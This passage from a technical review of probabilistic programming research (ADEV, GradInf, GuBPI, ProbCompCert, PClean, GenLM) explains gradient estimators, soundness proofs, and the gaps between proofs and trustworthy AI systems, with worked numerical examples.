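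Their full theorem uses quasi-Borel spaces for the semantics and covers programs with continuous choices and functions as values. ADEV's output is an unbiased estimator of the derivative if the program is well typed, its average is finite for every θ, and the verification condition holds.

### Kinks and recursion

The type system also rejects some harmless programs. The function ReLU, common in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero. If x is a draw from the standard normal distribution, ADEV rejects ReLU(x − θ), even though the input to ReLU is exactly zero with probability zero and the gradient estimates would be correct. ADEV is right to reject the similar expression ReLU(ReLU(x) − θ), because when θ = 0 the input to the outer ReLU is zero whenever x is negative, which happens in half of all runs. A more permissive checker would have to accept the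 first expression and still reject the second.

The theorem does not cover recursion. The group's prototype, a few dozen lines of Haskell, handles many recursive programs but not all. For example, a program that tosses a coin until it lands heads stops with probability 1, but with the enumerating coin, its translation tries both outcomes of every toss and never stops.

*ωPAP Spaces* (Huot, Lew and colleagues, 2023), a separate project, presents a semantics that does cover recursion and discontinuous operations. It uses functions whose domain splits into countably many well-behaved pieces, with a convergent power series describing the function near each point of a piece. Nearly every operation in today's numerical libraries fits this description, but many pathological functions that standard probability theory allows do not.

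Huot and colleagues use it to study ordinary AD on deterministic programs, where the computed derivative can be wrong at isolated inputs. For example, a program that returns 0 if x = 0 and x otherwise computes the identity function, but AD gives its derivative at 0 as 0 instead of 1. They prove that gradient descent on a differentiable function still converges with probability 1 if both the starting point and the learning rate are random. If either is fixed, gradient descent can fail, and they give programs in PyTorch, a machine learning library, for which it diverges. They also prove that the density of any probabilistic program that halts with probability 1 is differentiable almost everywhere, a property that many gradient-based inference algorithms require. These results do not extend ADEV's theorem to recursive programs.

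### Comparing two nearly identical runs

At about the same time, a different team, Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022), also extended forward-mode AD to random programs in *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness*. ADEV combines known estimators, whereas they derive a new one by imagining two runs that use the same random numbers, one at θ and one at θ + ε.

Suppose a coin returns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If it returns 0, the chance that a tiny increase ε in the probability would change the result to 1 is ε/0.4 = 2.5ε. The method therefore records the alternative result 1 with weight 2.5. The estimate is the weight times the change in the result, which is 2.5 when the coin returns 0 and 0 when it returns 1. Its average is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, the correct derivative. In general, the estimate is δ + w(Y − X), where δ is the derivative with all discrete outcomes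 held fixed, X is the actual result, Y is the alternative and w is its weight.

On ADEV's coin at θ = 0.8, this method gives 1.5 on tails and 0 on heads, the same estimates as REINFORCE. Adding 1 to both losses leaves the true derivative unchanged, but REINFORCE then gives −3.5 on tails and 1.25 on heads, and its variance rises tenfold, from 0.36 to 3.61. The new method's estimates stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the losses. For the number of heads in n tosses, Arya and colleagues show that the variance of the new method's estimates grows in proportion to n, while REINFORCE's grows in proportion to n³.

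The advantage comes with a narrower language. Lew and colleagues note that the method does not support general "if" statements and that it is unclear which other language features it supports. ADEV can also differentiate functions of averages, such as the exponential of an expected value.

### Gradients for variational inference

Forward-mode AD needs a separate calculation for each parameter, which rules out large neural networks. The original ADEV paper included no experiments. Becker and colleagues added a reverse mode, which handles many parameters at once, and built a version that runs on graphics processors. The user writes the model, guide and objective as programs. The system compiles the model and guide into code that simulates traces and computes densities, then applies ADEV to the objective. Becker and colleagues proved each step correct and showed that the final gradient estimates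 are unbiased if the objective is finite and the local domination condition holds.

Established systems don't always guarantee correct derivatives. Gen's default estimator assumes that the range of a random choice does not depend on the parameters being learned. Suppose a program draws x uniformly between 0 and b and returns it. The average is b/2, so its derivative with respect to b is 1/2. A REINFORCE estimate that ignores the moving endpoint is −x/b, which averages −1/2, so the optimizer moves b in the wrong direction. Pyro's default estimator can be biased when a program branches on a normal draw. Becker and colleagues' type system rejects both combinations of estimator and program.

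Their first experiment compared the automatically generated gradients with handwritten code for a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. They report an overhead of around 3 to 10 percent, but their measured averages range from about 4 percent (0.56 against 0.54 milliseconds) to 48 percent (1.58 against 1.07), depending on the batch size. The timings vary so much that the true overhead is hard to estimate.

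A harder test used Attend-Infer-Repeat, a model that infers how many handwritten digits an image contains, where they are and what they look like. One pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with REINFORCE, compared with 12.3 in Pyro, and 6.2 seconds with enumeration, compared with 122.9 in Pyro. The two systems run on different numerical libraries, JAX and PyTorch, so these times are weak evidence about ADEV itself. The convergence results are better evidence for programmable gradients. The best combination of objective and estimator, which Pyro cannot express, converged about ten times faster than Pyro's recommended estimator. That combination used measure-valued derivatives, which compare the program's results under two different distributions for the same random choice.

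Becker and colleagues compared objectives on a small problem with a ring-shaped posterior. Each objective is a lower bound on the log of the evidence, so higher is better. The standard objective reached −8.08 in both Pyro and the new system. Pyro's best result was −7.75, and a more elaborate objective available only in the new system reached −7.33.

### Turning differentiation into inference

Gaurav Arya and Moritz Schauer from the rival project joined Lew, Huot and Feras Saad to write *GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026). *GradInf* uses inference to compute gradients, whereas Becker and colleagues use gradients to do inference.

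Their main example is a queue of network packets served by 25 routers. At each event, a packet either joins the queue or leaves it, with probabilities that depend on the queue's length and the arrival rate θ. The goal is to find how the expected length after 50 events changes with θ. One could estimate this by simulating the queue at θ and at θ + ε and dividing the difference in length by ε, but if the simulations are independent, the estimate's variance grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

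GradInf first couples the two simulations by giving them the same random numbers. They then agree in almost every run, so nearly all of the computation produces a difference of zero. GradInf next fixes one queue's path and treats the other's as unknown, so an inference algorithm can concentrate on the rare cases where the paths diverge. For one fixed path, the probability of divergence is 0.83ε. Four simulated continuations ended with differences of 2, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 1, so the estimated derivative is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83. Variable elimination, an exact inference algorithm, instead adds up the probabilities of all continuations. It finds a final difference of 2 with probability 0.39ε, which gives a derivative of 2 × 0.39 = 0.78. The only sampling error then comes from the choice of the fixed path.

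Many older estimators, including REINFORCE and reparameterization, are particular pairings of a coupling with an inference algorithm, so using a better algorithm can improve on them. On the queue, variable elimination reduced variance by a factor of up to 16 after adjusting for running time. In case studies from finance and systems biology, new estimators based on sequential Monte Carlo improved on existing ones by a factor of up to 370. The soundness proofs for the program transformations use logical relations, as ADEV's do.

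## What do the proofs leave uncovered when the claim is that an AI system can be trusted?

The soundness proofs concern algorithms, but Mansinghka's group also makes broader claims about AI systems built from probabilistic programs. The group, which calls itself ProbComp, writes in an undated statement of its aims that probabilistic programs, unlike neural networks, "can report what they know, what they don't, and why", and that engineers can design, debug and test these programs in parts. It also hopes the programs will interpret real-world data without the "inexplicable failures" it associates with deep learning.

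The group's most direct remark about trust comes from George Matheos, in MIT News' *Probabilistic AI that knows how well it’s working* (2023). Matheos said that, as AI makes more decisions, safety and reliability will depend on "systems we can trust, which are aware of their uncertainty". This implies that a trustworthy system must be aware of its uncertainty, but not that such awareness is enough. Lew's claims are narrower. In the abstract for a 2025 thesis defense, Lew credits static types with eliminating "large classes of implementation bugs".

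None of these statements includes the claim that a soundness theorem makes an AI system trustworthy, though a reader who sees the proofs alongside the contrast with neural networks might infer it. The theorems do support part of ProbComp's claim. If a model describes the world correctly and inference computes its posterior exactly, the resulting probabilities are calibrated, so events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. The "why" comes from the trace, whose labels let a user see, for example, that the program attributed an odd reading to a faulty sensor.

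Beyond what the proofs establish, an AI system deserves trust only if its model fits the world, a finite run is accurate enough, the code matches the mathematics, and someone uses the answer sensibly.

### A correct posterior from a wrong model

If 5,100 of 10,000 voters in a poll back the leading candidate, the election program from the first section gives the candidate about a 98 percent chance of winning. But the program treats every respondent as a random voter. If the candidate's supporters were more willing to answer, and the poll overstates their share by two points, the true share is 49 percent and the candidate will lose. Exact inference still returns about 98 percent, and a larger poll with the same bias would push the figure closer to 100. According to an abstract for a talk at the University of Chicago, the guarantees of trustworthy AI in general hold only with respect to a certain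 model of the world.

One remedy is to treat the bias as another unknown. If the model draws it from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of three percentage points, the chance of winning falls to about 63 percent, and more polling of the same kind will barely change that. But the three-point figure is the modeler's judgment, and the soundness proof would hold with any other number.

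In *Embodied Cognition*, a lecture on robot perception, Mansinghka (2024) recommends a similar approach. The lab's programs encode "very broad states of ignorance, not narrow priors" (a prior is the probability distribution over the unknowns before any data come in). In a simulation shown at the lecture, the researchers tell a robot that it is in one room when it is in another. The robot's program treats the reliability of the sensors as unknown, both the share of readings that are outliers and the noise in the rest. When the robot drives out of the room and the walls don't match its map, the program first assigns more probability to unreliable sensors. After more readings, a wrong starting position becomes the simpler explanation, and the program corrects the error.

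This is a good demonstration of recovery from a mistake the model allows for, since the model already included bad sensors and other starting positions. If a mirror made a corridor look twice as long, and the model had no mirrors, the program would have to treat the readings as noise or as coming from a different location. A single simulated run also doesn't show how often the method fails.

### How far off a single run can be

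Even with the right model, a sound algorithm can give a poor answer in a single run. The exponential guide with rate 3 from the first section passes the type checkers, and its weights are right on average. But in a run of 1,000 draws, the largest is typically about 2.4, and 9 percent of the target's probability lies above that. Cutting that share tenfold, to about 0.9 percent, takes a thousand times as many draws.

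Unbiasedness limits how often the estimate of the evidence is far too large. Because the estimate can't be negative, the chance that it is at least ten times too large is at most one in ten. It can still be far too small in almost every run if it is occasionally enormous.

The group's answer is to have algorithms estimate their own accuracy. The MIT News article describes SMCP3, a version of sequential Monte Carlo that Matheos, Lew, Mansinghka and others developed at MIT and Berkeley. Earlier versions needed proposals simple enough for the software to calculate the exact probability of any guess. SMCP3 accepts any probabilistic program as a proposal and gives better estimates of the evidence. According to the article, these estimates can help show how well an algorithm is explaining the data "relative to an idealized Bayesian reasoner".

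The comparison relies on the fact that if Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of the evidence Z, the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z. Of two sound algorithms, the one with the higher average is therefore closer to the true value, log Z. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several partial runs, called particles, in parallel. In the article's comparison, SMCP3's average was already high with very few particles and stayed nearly flat up to ten, while a simple particle filter's average rose steeply between two and six before leveling off.

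A flat line can mislead, however. The faulty uniform guide from the first section also gave a very steady estimate, 0.632, and a sound guide that almost never samples some important region would give a similarly steady one. The idealized reasoner also assumes the model is correct, so a good score does not rule out a biased poll.

### Bounds that do not depend on chance

Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022) offer a stronger guarantee in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*. Their tool, GuBPI, computes lower and upper bounds on a posterior probability, and they prove that the true value always lies between them. Zaiser, then at Oxford, has since joined MIT, where he led the group's 2026 work on faster inference.

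GuBPI runs the program on whole intervals instead of random numbers and keeps track of every value the result could take. For example, it can bound the probability that a draw from the earlier exponential target is above 1. A program can generate an exponential draw as −ln(1 − u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. If the range of u is split into ten equal intervals, every u in the top three gives a result above 1, no u in the bottom six does, and the interval from 0.6 to 0.7 contains some of each. The probability must therefore be between 0.3 and 0.4, and the correct value is 0.368. The importance sampler with the uniform guide estimates this probability as 0, which these bounds rule out.

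For programs that score their runs against data, GuBPI also bounds the score on each interval. Under mild conditions, finer intervals bring the bounds as close to the true posterior as the user likes.

The main example is a pedestrian lost on a road, somewhere between 0 and 3 kilometers from home. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 kilometer in a random direction until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of about 1.1 kilometers, and the task is to infer the starting point. Beutner and colleagues ran importance sampling in the language Anglican and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based MCMC algorithm, in Pyro, and got clearly different answers. GuBPI's bounds were tight enough to prove Pyro's answer wrong. Anglican's answer fell within the bounds, so it is plausible but not proven exact.

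The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of random choices. With ten intervals per choice, three choices give 1,000 combinations and twenty give 10²⁰. Beutner and colleagues say that GuBPI generally struggles with such high-dimensional models and is best used to test inference software on small examples. For the large models that interest ProbComp, sampling is usually the only practical choice. After GuBPI, Zaiser worked with Ong and Andrzej Murawski on *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024).

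### From the proof to the running code

Proofs about probabilistic programs usually concern exact real numbers, but computers store floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Lew and colleagues note that their correctness results for ADEV do not account for floating-point error.

The difference is often harmless. If u is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, as in many random number generators, −ln(1 − u) cannot exceed about 36.7. An exponential guide sampled this way technically fails absolute continuity, but the region it misses has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The difference is serious in other cases, such as a close race, where any particular sequence of 1,100 votes has a probability of about 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰. The smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, so the computer rounds every importance weight to zero. Programmers avoid this by working with logarithms, but the correctness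 theorem doesn't require them to.

The code may also differ from the formal language in the proof. Zaiser and colleagues prove their method correct as a pair of explicit program transformations, but their Julia prototype gets the same effect with macros and function overloading. They call the prototype a faithful implementation, a reasonable engineering judgment that the theorem doesn't cover. Their evidence that Gen can silently compute wrong densities comes from testing an experimental feature that is off by default in Gen, partly because of its bugs.

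The same gap exists in GenJAX, the group's newer system, which Becker, Huot and colleagues presented in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (2026). "Vectorized" means that one operation runs on many inputs at once, which suits graphics processors. According to the GenJAX documentation, gradient estimates are unbiased but "may have variance", in line with ADEV's theorem. But the documentation gives the REINFORCE estimate as f(X) + f(X)·∇log p(X), and the first term should be the derivative of f. For the coin game in the previous section, at θ = 0.8, estimates from this formula would average 0.32 instead of 0.3. The discrepancy would reach two standard errors after about 4,000 tosses. The error is in an explanatory comment, and the code may well be right. Still, a programmer who followed the comment would get a biased estimator despite the theorem.

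### Proofs that a computer checks

Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan narrowed this gap for Stan, a widely used language for statistical models. Their 2023 paper, *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, describes a bug in Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 that slightly biased the results of almost every program and went unnoticed for more than six months. Tassarotti and Tristan built ProbCompCert, a compiler for part of Stan, and verified three of its steps in Coq, a proof assistant that checks each line of a proof by computer.

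In one step, the compiler replaces a bounded variable with one that can take any real value. For example, it writes the vote share v as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is any real number. It must then multiply the density by v(1 − v), because equal changes in u do not produce equal changes in v. If it left out this factor, the posterior for the 100-voter poll would be proportional to v⁵⁰(1 − v)⁴⁸ instead of v⁵¹(1 − v)⁴⁹. The mean would be 0.5100 instead of 0.5098, and a user would need about 250,000 independent draws to detect the difference.

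The work also turned up an error in Stan's reference manual, which described two ways of writing a model as equivalent when they sometimes differ. But verification took a lot of effort. The three steps take up 530 lines of code and 5,760 lines of proof, plus about 4,000 lines for the semantics and supporting mathematics.

Even so, the Coq proof covers only ProbCompCert's density calculation, not the code that proposes new values or the loop that runs MCMC, so it does not establish that the output follows the posterior. It also treats floating-point numbers as exact, using axioms that Tassarotti and Tristan admit are false, so it can't rule out rounding errors. They argue that many past bugs, including the one that went unnoticed for six months, would have been errors even with exact arithmetic.

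Mansinghka's group writes its soundness proofs by hand rather than in a proof assistant. The files published with Zaiser and colleagues' 2026 paper, for instance, consist of Julia code and benchmarks. The proofs cover much richer languages than ProbCompCert does, including ones where programs can pass functions around, which Tassarotti and Tristan leave to future work. But reviewers can miss a mistake in a long handwritten proof, and no automated check confirms that the software matches the proof.

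### Cleaning records and steering language models

Lew's thesis presents extensions to Gen and two specialized systems, PClean and GenLM, as evidence that the methods work in practice. The MIT Probabilistic Computing Project describes PClean as a language for "scalable Bayesian data cleaning". The user writes a model of how the records in a database arise and how errors get into them, and inference identifies entries that are probably wrong. Lew reports that PClean detected thousands of errors across millions of records from Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people.

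Those numbers show that the method works at a useful scale, but not how many errors it missed or how many correct entries it flagged. Both depend on the model. If the model assumes that a clinic's name identifies a single clinic, the method may wrongly change the address of a second clinic with the same name. Lew calls this kind of reasoning auditable, which seems fair here because an auditor could find the assumption in the program and change it.

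GenLM controls the output of language models. The language model acts as a prior over texts, and the user adds constraints, for example that a piece of code must be valid. A common shortcut is to block each invalid word as it comes up, but this distorts the probabilities. Suppose a language model begins a program with A 90 percent of the time and with B otherwise, and that 1 percent of the programs that begin with A turn out valid, compared with 90 percent of those that begin with B. Then 0.09/(0.009 + 0.09), or 91 percent, of valid programs begin with B. Yet if invalid words are blocked at the second step, 90 percent of the programs produced still begin with A. Weighting programs that begin with A by 0.01 and those that begin with B by 0.9 corrects this.

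Lew reported in 2025 that this kind of inference let small open models outperform GPT-4 on several benchmarks for code and constrained text. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. *Scaling Bayesian inference for generative models via probabilistic programming*, a later thesis from the group by Loula Guimarães de Campos (2025), adds adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which discards candidates that break a constraint and corrects for this with weights. The thesis reports better results than existing approaches at turning plain-language instructions into structured programs in several domains. It also develops Bayesian models of data tables that scale to hundreds of millions of rows.

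For GenLM, sound inference means sampling correctly from the language model's own distribution, restricted to texts that meet the constraints. A text that meets the constraints can still be wrong, as when valid code does the wrong thing. If the language model assigns high probability to a false statement and no constraint excludes it, exact inference will preserve the mistake.

### The contrast with neural networks

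GenLM also blurs ProbComp's distinction between probabilistic programs and neural networks, since it contains a neural network. A language model can decline to answer a question or attach a probability to its answer, so the claim that neural networks can't report their uncertainty is too sweeping. The more important question is how reliable those reports are. The 2023 MIT News article makes the narrower complaint that conversational systems confidently make up facts and, after reinforcement learning, often estimate their own uncertainty poorly.

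Avoiding made-up facts is not enough, since a model could do that by refusing every question. Declining to answer is also less informative than a posterior, which gives a probability for each possible answer. But a probabilistic program can answer only questions that its model covers, whereas a language model can attempt questions on almost any subject.

### From a probability to a decision

A system can do harm even if its probabilities are right. Suppose a car's perception program correctly gives a 2 percent chance that a shape ahead is a pedestrian. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance exceeds 0.1 percent. But if its planner brakes only above 50 percent, the car drives on.

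ProbComp aims to report uncertainty "in common-sense terms to downstream clients", which leaves the decision to those clients. Mansinghka considers perception a more fundamental problem than planning. In the lecture, he argued that the failures of self-driving cars have been failures of perception, not of the control systems that rely on it, though he allowed that planning has its own challenges. ADEV can help tune a planner to maximize its average reward in simulation. But if the engineer's reward counts collisions but not near misses, ADEV's unbiased gradients will lead toward a planner that ignores near misses too.
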